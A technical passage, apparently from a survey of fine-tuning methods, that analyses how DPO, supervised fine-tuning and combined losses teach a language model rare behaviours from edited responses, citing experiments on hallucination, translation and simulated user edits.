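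The penalty can keep a behaviour rare if the reward has a maximum. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) defines the reward for a response as the share of the reference model's own samples that score no higher than it does, so the reward cannot exceed 1. Under the paper's loss, the target probability of the best possible response is about $1/\beta$ times its reference probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the warning would go from 1 letter in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and with $\beta$ at 0.003 it would reach about 3% of letters. Training this way can only do roughly what picking the best of $1/\beta + 1$ samples would do. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that means picking the best of 11 letters, which will almost never contain a warning.

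### When the gradient fades too early

The objective describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. Whether training gets there depends on the gradient. For one pair, write the DPO margin as $m = \beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)]$. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

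The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, however improbable the chosen response is, and shrinks as the margin grows. Yang and colleagues' second argument is that the weight approaches zero while the chosen response is still too improbable to sample.

If training raises the average log-probability of a 200-token chosen response from −1.4 to −1.2 per token, the total rises by 40 nats, and the response becomes about $2 \times 10^{17}$ times as likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this adds 4 to the margin, and the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.018. The model has then almost stopped learning from the pair, but it still would not write anything like the chosen response, which averages −1.2 per token when the model's own text might average −0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the same gain adds only 0.4 to the margin and leaves a weight of about 0.40.

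Measurements by Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, fit this account. They trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems with $\beta$ at 0.1. In one of their four settings, the chosen response was the solution supplied with the dataset and the rejected one came from the 33-billion-parameter model. These are the average log-probabilities per token:

| Model | Chosen, before | Chosen, after | Rejected, before | Rejected, after |
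|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | −1.68 | −1.63 | −0.92 | −1.23 |
| 33 billion parameters | −1.43 | −1.27 | −0.35 | −0.43 |

If both responses had 200 tokens, the larger model's margin would be about 4.6 after training, and the weight on the pair's gradient would be about 0.01. The chosen solutions would still be far less likely under the model than its own text was at the start. In the smaller model, about six-sevenths of the change in margin came from the rejected responses becoming less likely. A pair's gradient can therefore shrink to almost nothing while the probability of the chosen response hardly changes.

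This problem affects short edits much less. Suppose the warning opens the letter, and training raises the probability of its first token from 1 in 10,000 to 90%. The chosen letter gains 9.1 nats from that token, and the draft loses 2.3 because it opens differently. If nothing else changes, the margin is 1.14, the same as the reward gap above, and the weight is still 0.24. Even if the warning's other 24 tokens, at −0.8 nats each, became certain before the first token's probability changed, they would add only 1.9 to the margin and leave a weight of 0.13. Early saturation is mainly a risk for full rewrites and fresh answers from another model, where many slightly unfamiliar tokens can each gain a little.

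The first training steps are also more favourable than one might expect for responses the model never writes. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO comes close to SFT on the chosen responses when those responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current policy. Because probabilities sum to 1, the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own samples is zero. The updates that push down a large number of these samples therefore cancel out, leaving the push towards the chosen responses.

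Their proof assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent, but an edit depends on its draft. This doesn't matter at the first step, because every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5 and the cancellation then only requires the drafts to be ordinary samples from the policy. In later steps, the weights differ between pairs and the stored drafts no longer match what the policy writes, so training resembles SFT less.

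Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, drawing new rejected responses as training went on. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 37.6% with DPO and to 35.8% with SFT on the same chosen responses. On a smaller dataset, DPO reached 19.0% and SFT reached 18.7%.

### How a chosen response can become less likely

The loss can also improve while both responses become less likely. If the chosen letter loses 20 nats and the draft loses 60, the margin at a $\beta$ of 0.1 is 4, the same as if the chosen letter had gained 40 and the draft had not changed. Razin and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use the term in *DPO-Shift* and cite several other groups that saw the same thing, including Pal and colleagues (2024). In their own test, they ran DPO on a fine-tuned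 Llama 3-8B with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from many models. The average log-probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell, even on test pairs that the model had not trained on.

The lost probability must go to responses outside the pair. Yan and colleagues show this in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appear in the training pairs. The chosen responses became more likely, then less likely, while the two unseen ones gained probability. The paper acknowledges that training on the same few pairs for 500 epochs exaggerates the effect. For the budget letter, the probability could go to letters that leave out the total, or to something nobody would want.

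A single training step shows when displacement happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities and $\eta$ the learning rate. To a first approximation, a step on one pair changes the chosen response's log-probability by

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big).$$

The first term is the push towards the chosen response, and the second is the side effect of pushing down the rejected one. If the two gradients point in similar directions, making the rejected response less likely also lowers the probability of the chosen one. The chosen response becomes less likely overall when $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. *DPO-Shift* reports that $g_w \cdot g_l$ was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs in the fine-tuned Llama model. In most pairs, pushing down the rejected response therefore worked against the chosen one, though not necessarily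 enough to make it less likely overall.

*DPO-Shift* attributes displacement largely to the similarity between chosen and rejected responses, which tends to give them similar gradients. In one of its examples from UltraFeedback, the chosen and rejected answers are both "Female." In another, both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one adds that he is the protagonist.

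The measurements in *3D-Properties* support the explanation. Across the paper's four settings, the chosen responses became less likely only when both responses came from the same model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, their average log-probability per token fell from −0.92 to −0.97, yet this setting produced the best mathematics results. A small loss of probability does little harm if the model can already write many other good solutions. With an edited letter, the policy has no such alternatives, because it almost never writes any letter with a warning.

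### What this means for small edits

Similarity was also the main argument for using edits. But a draft letter and the same letter with one sentence added are about as similar as a useful pair can be, so the displacement argument seems to count against using them.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because near-identical pairs come in two kinds. The two answers about Dan don't differ in any way a model should learn, so enlarging the gap between them can only distort its other habits. The budget pair also differs in only a short stretch of text, but that text is exactly what the developer wants to teach.

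The position of the difference also matters. If the warning comes at the end, everything before it is the same in both letters and cancels. Where the draft stops and the chosen letter continues, both halves of the pair have the same effect, because making the policy less likely to stop makes it more likely to continue. Every later token of the warning appears only in the chosen letter, so nothing in the pair directly lowers its probability. Some interference is still possible, since the warning repeats the figure 42,800 and perhaps a few phrases from the letter.

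If the warning comes first, the terms for the rest of the letter cancel only approximately, and small imbalances can add up. If each of the letter's 260 tokens loses 0.05 nats of log-probability, the letter loses 13 nats in total, which is more than the 9.1 nats that the warning's first token gains when its probability rises to 90%. The whole chosen letter would then be less likely than before, even though the policy had learned to open with a warning. A developer should therefore track the log-probability of the warning as well as that of the whole letter.

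### Pairs written entirely by people

Preference training may not make a model write more like a person, even when people wrote both responses in every pair. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on Reddit and StackExchange answers that people had written and voted on, then ran DPO on pairs of those answers. The model became better at predicting which answers people prefer, but it assigned lower probability to human answers it had not seen, and its own output became less human-like. When they skipped the first step, learning from human text during DPO offset some of the loss, but in most settings the probability of unseen human answers still ended lower than it started.

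They attribute this to how preference training weights answers, an explanation that doesn't depend on the pairs being similar. If the reference model already matches the distribution of human answers, any reward that favours some answers over others moves the ideal policy away from that distribution. To test this without DPO, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly on the same answers with different weights. Compared with equal weighting, favouring either popular or unpopular answers lowered the probability of unseen human answers. Assigning the same weights at random lowered it at least as much.

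This result is only limited evidence about edits, because a developer who wants the warning doesn't need the policy to reproduce the full variety of human letters, and a successful preference method should make letters without the warning less likely. Another experiment in the paper is closer to human edits. It used DPO with human answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. This restored human-like writing only to a limited extent, which varied between subjects. Fitting the human answers directly worked better.

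### Tests with corrected or expert answers

Yang and colleagues support the "never" claim with experiments in which LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, answered 4,800 image prompts. GPT-4V, a stronger model, then corrected the hallucinations with as few changes as possible. DPO hardly changed the average log-probabilities of 200 heavily revised responses. They rose clearly only when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the corrected text before DPO.

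However, the averages cover whole responses, so they can hide a large change in a few words. In the invented batch of budget letters, raising the probability of the warning's first token from 1 in 10,000 to 90% would move a letter's average only from −0.56 to −0.52. Yang and colleagues chose heavily revised responses, so this is less likely to explain their result. The difference in learning rates could explain more of it. The rate was $10^{-6}$ for DPO and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning could change the model much more.

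The model also improved without the fine-tuning step. The share of responses with a hallucination on AMBER, a test of image descriptions, fell from 34.7% to 22.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 31.8% to 27.5% for the 13-billion-parameter model. That run probably kept the extra loss terms that the paper adds to DPO, and these may explain some of the improvement. Still, the improvement would be unlikely if the method learned nothing from corrections.

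The two findings could both hold because a model can stop hallucinating by making its old false statements less likely, without becoming more likely to write the corrected text. The 7-billion-parameter model also mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the pictures, with coverage falling from 51.6% to 48.0%. Making faulty text less likely can be enough to remove a fault from the draft, but it can't add a warning about the total, because there are countless other letters without one.

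In *3D-Properties*, the chosen solutions came with the dataset, so the pairs resemble full rewrites more than edits. GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers to problems from two mathematics tests. The table shows the share of answers that received full marks.

| Model | Before DPO | Both responses from a Baichuan2 model | Dataset solution chosen, Baichuan2 answer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 32.2% | 37.1% | 32.9% |
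| 33 billion parameters | 44.5% | 47.5% | 44.2% |

Yan and colleagues call pairs with dataset solutions detrimental, but on average both models ended within a point of where they began. Behind that small average change, the larger model improved from 25.7% to 29.2% on problems like those in its training data and dropped from 79.5% to 72.2% on the other test. The comparison is also less clean for the smaller model, because its supposedly on-policy answers came from the larger one. Those answers had an average log-probability of −0.92 per token under the smaller model and −0.36 under the larger model.

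### Tests with both answers from other models

Other experiments compare training on a model's own samples with training on pairs in which both responses come from elsewhere. They show whether unfamiliar text is a general obstacle for DPO, but they do not isolate the effect of an off-policy chosen response.

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had either the model or a much larger one write five answers per prompt, and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's own samples with the answers in UltraFeedback, and labeled both datasets with the same judge. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

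| Starting model | Source of the other text | Before DPO | After DPO on own samples | After DPO on other text | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B | 22.6% | 48.1% | 46.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.9% | 68.4% | 65.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Athene-70B | 47.9% | 68.4% | 57.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 24.6% | 34.0% | 27.7% | Sun and colleagues |
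| Zephyr-7B, after SFT only | UltraFeedback | 8.1% | 13.7% | 20.8% | Sun and colleagues |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 20.8% | 33.3% | 23.8% | Sun and colleagues |
| Phi-2 | UltraFeedback | 5.8% | 4.2% | 6.0% | Sun and colleagues |

Off-policy text improved the score in every row, though barely for Phi-2. In the first two rows it did nearly as well as the model's own samples. *InCo-DPO* says that on-policy data always did better for instruction-tuned models, but in its appendix Gemma-2-2B-it reached 50.7% with Qwen's text and 50.4% with its own.

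### Quality, distance and training stage

The quality of the text the model did not write explains part of the disagreement. Matrenok and colleagues tried four training methods, including DPO, on two datasets. The answers in Magpie-Air come from a model stronger than the two they trained, and most methods did best on those answers. The answers in UltraFeedback were worse than what their models already wrote, and most methods did best on the model's own samples instead. The researchers picked each method's best run from a search that sometimes included SFT on the chosen answers first, so some of those runs may not be preference training alone.

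The gains that Pan and colleagues found from better chosen responses fit this pattern. With the worst available answer as the rejected response, replacing low-quality chosen answers with the best ones raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. The paper classes all of this text as off-policy. Some on-policy data still helped. Replacing 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected response came from the model raised the score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

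How far a response is from what the model would write also matters. Wang and colleagues measure this by comparing the probability of each token with the average probability of tokens the model would sample at that point, so text typical of the model scores close to 1. For Gemma-2-9B-it, the model's own samples scored 0.91 and Qwen's answers scored 0.54. Training on Qwen's answers led to a lower final score even though they had a higher reward, which suggests that the harm from their unfamiliar style outweighed the benefit of their higher quality.

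How far training responses can be from a model's own depends partly on $\beta$. When Matrenok and colleagues trained a Llama model with their quantile method, its own samples worked better at a $\beta$ of 0.1, while the more distant answers from Magpie-Air worked better at 0.003 and gave the best result overall. They warn that such a weak penalty suits narrow tasks and would not give stable results in the long training runs that developers use for general assistants.

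The third factor is how much training the model has already had. Sun and colleagues propose that a model needs varied answers early, because it doesn't yet produce anything close to what the judge prefers, and good answers later, when its own samples are worth refining. They tested this on Zephyr by comparing answers from UltraFeedback with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better but less varied. In the first round, the UltraFeedback answers raised the score by 12.7 points and the Llama answers by 5.4. In the second, the gains were 3.0 and 8.6 points, respectively.

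Wang and colleagues also found that off-policy text did better for a model that had only had SFT. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because their model and the Zephyr model are both fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B from the same 2023 project, so the two papers may have observed the same quirk. The Magpie-Air result adds a little support, since one of the models tested was a Llama that had only had SFT.

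A light edit of the budget letter does well on two of these factors because it is much better than the draft in the respect that matters, and all but a few of its tokens are likely under the policy. A full rewrite by a person or another model has the same advantage in quality but is much further from what the policy would write. However, all these experiments measure general quality or accuracy on ordinary problems. None starts with a behaviour of known, near-zero frequency and measures how often the trained model shows it.

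Sun and colleagues suggest a way to choose between the two kinds of data. For each prompt, a judge compares two of the model's own answers with two from the other source. If the model's answers win more than half of these comparisons, the developer should train on the model's own samples. The model's answers won 62% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 40% for Zephyr before any preference training and 23% for Phi-2, and the rule correctly predicted the better dataset in all three cases. It failed once, for a Zephyr model that had already been trained on its own samples. That model's answers won 58% of the comparisons, but it still gained more from UltraFeedback.

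On the budget prompts, the rule would need a judge that checks whether the letter reports both figures. A judge that scores general quality might rate the policy's fluent letters above an editor's rewrites, and following the rule would then mean sampling more.

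## Fine-tuning on the revisions before or alongside preference training

Preference training alone can leave a revision almost as improbable as before. Supervised fine-tuning on the revision raises its probability directly, so developers often use both. They can fine-tune first and then run preference training, or add the two losses together and train once.

### What each loss contributes

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. A policy assigns a probability of 0.2 to the chosen answer, 0 to the rejected answer and 0.8 to the third. The policy's DPO loss is zero because DPO compares only the chosen and rejected answers, but its SFT loss would reach zero only if the chosen answer had a probability of 1.

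SFT has the opposite weakness, because its data don't show what was wrong with the draft. When Berger and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model on human edits, the uncorrected drafts also became more likely, although the model never trained on them. An edit and its draft share most of their words, so making one more likely tends to make the other more likely too. In Russian the drafts gained more than the edits, and the average gap between them on the test set shrank from 0.161 to 0.133 nats per token.

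How much this matters depends on the fault. If every training letter opens with the warning about the wrong total, SFT also makes letters with other openings less likely, because the probabilities of the first token sum to 1. Preference training can then add little. But if some of the revised letters lack the warning, SFT also teaches the policy to omit it sometimes, and preference training can make the policy include it more often.

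Faults scattered through a long response are harder to remove with SFT. SFT on a corrected image description makes one accurate sentence more likely, but the model may still invent a different object in another picture. Training on a preference pair also lowers the probability of the invented text.

### Fine-tuning first

The developer fine-tunes the policy on the screened revisions, pairing each with the user's original request, and then uses a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model for DPO. The preference pairs can stay the same, with the revision as the chosen response and the original draft as the rejected one.

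Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of letters that include the warning from 1 in 10,000 to 30%. Reaching 90% then requires a reward gap of about $3.0\beta$ with the fine-tuned model as the reference, compared with $11.4\beta$ with the original model.

If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, the gains from fine-tuning count towards the DPO margin. The chosen letter has gained 8.0 nats and the draft has lost about 0.4, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the pair starts with a margin of 0.84 and a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.5. The problem is much worse for full rewrites. If a rewrite gains 40 nats during fine-tuning and the draft's probability stays the same, the weight starts at about 0.02, and DPO hardly trains on the pair. If the developer uses the fine-tuned model as the reference instead, the KL penalty no longer holds the policy near the original model, so it doesn't undo damage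 from the fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned model can also generate new preference pairs. If 30% of its letters contain the warning, four samples will include at least one letter with it and one without it for about 75% of prompts, compared with about 0.04% before fine-tuning. In its original Constitutional AI experiment, Anthropic fine-tuned a model on revisions and then compared new samples from it.

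In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar order with the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their first round used DPO instead of SFT, with answers from existing datasets as the chosen responses. It lowered the share of image descriptions that mentioned a nonexistent object from 55.0% to 48.7%. A second round on pairs sampled from the updated model lowered it to 13.7%. When they used dataset answers as the chosen responses in the second round too, the rate fell only to 24.3%. Supplied text may therefore be most useful at the start, although this experiment doesn't show how well SFT would have worked in the first round.

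### Adding the losses

The alternative is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the SFT term. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) uses this loss under the name RPO, because DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response.

The gradient shows how the extra term helps. Let $w = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the DPO margin. For one pair,

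$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -(\lambda + w)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

At the start of training, $w$ is $\beta/2$, or 0.05 when $\beta$ is 0.1. It shrinks as the margin grows, but $\lambda$ stays the same, so training continues to raise the chosen response's probability after DPO alone would almost have stopped. The extra term also makes likelihood displacement less common. With DPO alone, displacement occurs when $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. The extra term raises that threshold to $(1 + \lambda/w)\,\|g_w\|^2$, which is twice as high when $\lambda$ equals $w$.

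*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, of five values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.5, 0.03 gave the best AlpacaEval 2 score. The researchers stopped at 0.5 because at that value the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, and they wanted SFT to regularise training without dominating it.

Developers can't safely copy such values without knowing whether the code averages the SFT loss over tokens or sums it. The DPO loss starts at $\log 2$ (about 0.69), so at a $\lambda$ of 0.5 the SFT loss must have been about 1.4. A sum over a few hundred tokens would usually be far higher, so the code probably took the average. For a 285-token letter, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 then adds only about 0.002 to the gradient on each token's log-probability, compared with 0.05 from DPO at the start of training. If the code sums the loss instead,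 the same $\lambda$ makes the SFT gradient ten times as large as the DPO gradient from the first step.

A small $\lambda$ also makes most sense when the policy already writes good responses and only needs to keep doing so. If the policy almost never writes the wanted response, much of the early increase in that response's probability has to come from the SFT term, and the $\lambda$ that works best for general chat quality may be too low.

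### Corrected image descriptions

Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuning before preference training on LLaVA-1.5, using the same 4,800 prompts and minimal GPT-4V corrections as in their experiments with preference training alone. They call the method OPA-DPO, for on-policy alignment followed by DPO. They fine-tuned the model for two passes on both the corrections and the dataset's own answers. The fine-tuned model then served as the reference model for four passes of preference training, which treated both kinds of answer as better than the model's draft.

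Their preference loss also has two extra terms. One trains the model to give a good answer a lower probability when 30% of the image's pixels are masked, so that its answers depend on the image. The other, called an anchor, discourages the model from giving good answers a lower probability than the reference model does, much as an added SFT term would.

The table shows results on AMBER. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that contain a hallucination, and coverage is the share of the picture's labelled objects that the response mentions.

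| Training | Hallucination rate, 7B | Coverage, 7B | Hallucination rate, 13B | Coverage, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| SFT alone | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| Preference training alone | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| SFT, then preference training | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

For the smaller model, each step alone removed about a third of the hallucinated responses. If the second step had removed the same share of what the first left as it did alone, the rate would have fallen to about 15%, but it fell to 11.6%. The same calculation for the larger model gives 18.5%, and the actual rate was 12.8%. On Object HalBench, a second test, the larger model again did better than calculated, while the smaller one did slightly worse. Both steps clearly contributed, but the evidence that they reinforce each other is weaker.

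The sizes of the two training steps fit the proposed division of labour. On 200 heavily revised responses, SFT moved the 7-billion-parameter model by an average KL divergence of 0.276 per token. Preference training then moved the fine-tuned model by only 0.025, but halved the hallucination rate. Preference training alone had moved the original model by 0.039.

### Whether extra training explains the gain

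The combined method trains for longer than either step alone, which could explain some of its advantage. A combined run on half the data helps check this. Two passes of SFT and four of preference training on 2,400 examples amount to 14,400 example passes. Preference training alone on all 4,800 examples amounts to 19,200, assuming it also ran for four passes. The combined run still had a lower hallucination rate, at 15.1% versus 22.6% for the smaller model and 15.7% versus 27.5% for the larger one.

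More SFT data wouldn't have closed the gap either, since Yang and colleagues found that it brought little improvement without preference training. But the learning rate for SFT was 20 times as high as for preference training, and they don't report running preference training alone at a higher rate. Some of the benefit of adding SFT may therefore come from larger updates. They also didn't test SFT on the corrections without the dataset answers, so the result doesn't show how much the corrections alone contributed.

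### Fewer errors or fewer details

SFT slightly raised coverage, and the preference step lowered it again. Yang and colleagues say the final models avoid uncertain claims and sometimes leave out true details. In their examples, one description no longer mentions the trees around three walkers, and another omits the phone a man is holding. Yu and colleagues report even lower coverage, 45.5%, for the 7-billion-parameter model.

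Omission doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture also fell for the smaller model, from 7.7% to 2.2%. Its score on LLaVA-Bench, which tests general helpfulness, barely changed, from 83.0 before training to 83.2 after.

The trade-off looks worse on a newer model. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied OPA-DPO to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and scored its AMBER descriptions with the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of mentioned objects that were really present. OPA-DPO lowered the score from 76.5 to 67.8, while plain DPO raised it to 77.7. Before training, the model's coverage was 64.0%, and only 4.9% of the objects it mentioned were absent from the picture. If OPA-DPO didn't raise that error rate, a score of 67.8 means coverage fell to between 51% and 53%. When a model already makes few errors, making it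 more cautious helps little and can remove many correct details.

The policy could learn a similar shortcut for the budget letter by leaving out any total, which avoids repeating the wrong figure but doesn't warn the user. A test that only checks that 42,800 is absent from the letter would count this as a success.

Yang and colleagues also show a few examples that resemble the missing warning more closely. They asked the models about things that weren't in the picture, such as a girl's outfit when the picture showed a basketball. The original model invented an answer, and preference training alone generally didn't change this. SFT alone didn't always fix it, but after both steps the model pointed out the false premise. They don't report how often this happened, so the examples only suggest that combining the two steps can teach a model to tell users about their mistakes.

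### Translation edits

Berger and colleagues (2024) tested both recipes using edits by professional translators. They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, on 7,000 English-German and 9,290 English-Russian examples, with the translator's edit as the chosen response and the machine draft as the rejected one.

For preference training they used identity preference optimization (IPO), which resembles DPO but trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead of an ever larger one. Their summed loss is the SFT loss plus the IPO loss. The scores come from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality where higher is better.

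| Translations | English-German | English-Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts in the dataset | 94.47 | 91.35 |
| Human edits in the dataset | 97.01 | 93.78 |
| Model before training | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| SFT | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Summed loss | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| SFT, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| SFT, then summed loss | 97.57 | 94.76 |

In German, preference training alone did about as well as SFT, and the three combinations did slightly better, with no significant differences among them. On MetricX, a second automatic measure, preference training alone scored almost exactly the same as SFT followed by preference training. The untrained model could already translate into German, so fine-tuning it first made little difference.

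For translation into Russian, preference training alone left the model far below the quality of the drafts. Before training, the model often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the source text. Preference training could do little to correct this, because the edit and the draft were both real translations. The model needed to learn what the two had in common, which mostly cancels in the preference loss. SFT taught it to translate, and preference training then improved the result.

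This problem differs from the missing warning, which appears only in the chosen letter. The Russian result is therefore strong evidence for running SFT first when the model can't do the basic task, but weaker evidence when a competent model leaves out one sentence.

The changes in probability also fit the division of labour. In German, IPO alone made both the edits and the drafts less likely. With SFT first, the edits became more likely than under the original model, while the drafts stayed near or below their original level. The amount of training again differed between methods, which could explain some of the difference between the last two rows. In Russian, training with the summed loss after SFT ran for ten passes before a stopping rule ended it, compared with two for IPO after SFT.

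### What theory predicts for user edits

Misra and colleagues ask when SFT should learn more than DPO from users' edits to a model's drafts, and when DPO should learn more. Their balance assumption is that if the drafts already came from the ideal policy $\pi^*$, users would edit one response into another as often as the reverse, so the distribution of responses would stay the same.

When the drafts come from the reference model, editing brings their distribution closer to the ideal. Write $q \circ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the distribution of edited drafts, and let $\gamma$ be the smallest probability that a user turns any given draft into the best response. Misra and colleagues prove that

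$$\| q \circ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - \pi^* \|_{\mathrm{TV}} \le (1-\gamma)\,\| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - \pi^* \|_{\mathrm{TV}}.$$

The total variation (TV) distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of responses. SFT learns to reproduce the edited drafts, so even with unlimited data, its error bound stays above zero by an amount that depends on $1-\gamma$ and on how far the reference model was from the ideal. If users usually fix only part of a draft, $\gamma$ is small and SFT learns to write partly fixed drafts.

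The guarantee for DPO doesn't depend on $\gamma$, because a partial improvement still shows which direction is better. With enough data the error can become as small as desired. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, it is enough for the number of edits to be of the order of

$$\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta^2\,\sigma'(-V)^2\,\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. $V$ is at least twice the largest value of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ that any of those policies gives to a response. $C$ measures how poorly the pairs cover what the policies might write. It is large if some policies write text that neither the reference model nor the ideal policy would produce, because the edits provide little information about that text.

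The slope $\sigma'(-V)$ shrinks almost exponentially as $V$ grows, which raises the data requirement for rare responses. Raising the probability of the budget warning from 1 in 10,000 to 90% increases its log-probability by 9.1 nats, so with $\beta$ at 0.1, $V$ must be at least 1.8. The data requirement is then about four times what it is when $V$ is near zero. For a full rewrite that has to gain 40 nats, $V$ is at least 8 and the factor is more than 500,000. These are worst-case guarantees, so actual training may need far less data, but they agree with the earlier argument that DPO handles short edits better than long rewrites.

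### Experiments with simulated users

To test these predictions, Misra and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write summaries and emails for a simulated user, played by Qwen3-32B. The user had hidden preferences, such as for bullet points or a question-and-answer format, that depended on the kind of source text. A strong user edited each draft to satisfy all the relevant preferences, while a weak user picked only some of them to satisfy each time.

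They trained separate models on strong and weak edits, using 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails, and tested every model on 200 new requests from a strong user. The table gives the mean edit cost over three runs. Edit cost is the number of word changes the user made divided by the length of the model's response, so lower is better, and a value above 1 means the user made more changes than the response had words.

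| Training | Summaries, strong edits | Summaries, weak edits | Emails, strong edits | Emails, weak edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Summed loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The SFT results fit the theory. On summaries, SFT on strong edits greatly reduced the edit cost. SFT on weak edits hardly reduced it, although those runs varied widely. With weak edits, DPO did better than SFT on both tasks.

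The theory doesn't explain why DPO made summaries worse when it trained on strong edits. Strong users probably changed more of each draft, so their edits may have been further from what the model would write. DPO would then have had more unfamiliar text to learn from. The summed loss did by far the best in this setting, perhaps because it raises that text's probability directly.

On emails, DPO matched the summed loss with strong edits and clearly beat it with weak ones. The initial drafts needed fewer changes, so DPO may have had less trouble learning from the edits. Misra and colleagues suggest that a poor choice of $\lambda$ could explain the weaker result for the summed loss. They chose each method's settings by the likelihood that the trained model assigned to 200 held-out edits. SFT trains the model to increase this likelihood, but the model with the highest likelihood may not be the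 one whose drafts need the least editing.

When Llama 3.3 70B played the user at test time, the summed loss did better than DPO on emails with strong edits (0.24 compared with 0.30), but DPO still did better on emails with weak edits. The small differences on emails therefore depend partly on which model plays the user, while the large differences on summaries appeared with both models.

The last row of the table is for a bandit algorithm, which avoids the need to choose a method in advance. It tried the models trained by the other three methods and gradually favoured the one whose drafts needed the fewest changes. It was never the best option, but it avoided the worst results of SFT and DPO. A developer could use this approach if real users' edits give quick and meaningful feedback.

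DPO and the summed loss also made models repeat text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off every response, whatever the training method, once it had repeated 200 characters in a row, and then computed the costs. The costs are therefore for trimmed text, and a product without this cutoff would give users worse drafts. The results also come from simulated users, and real people are less likely to follow the balance assumption.

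### Choosing a recipe and noticing when it fails

Fine-tuning first is the better choice when the policy almost never shows the behaviour or can't do the underlying task. The developer can measure the result before preference training starts and draw new samples from the fine-tuned model. The summed loss is simpler when the policy already finds the edits fairly likely and the main worry is that DPO will make them less likely. The translation study, the only one here that compares the two directly, found no clear difference in German, where the model was already competent, and an advantage for fine-tuning first in Russian, where it wasn't.

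For the budget letter, the developer should start with SFT and check whether the policy now gives the warning when it should. If it does, preference training may not be worth the risk of lost detail. Preference training is more useful if the policy still omits the warning too often or has learned to warn about budgets that add up correctly. In the second case, pairs in which the rejected letter contains a false warning can help.

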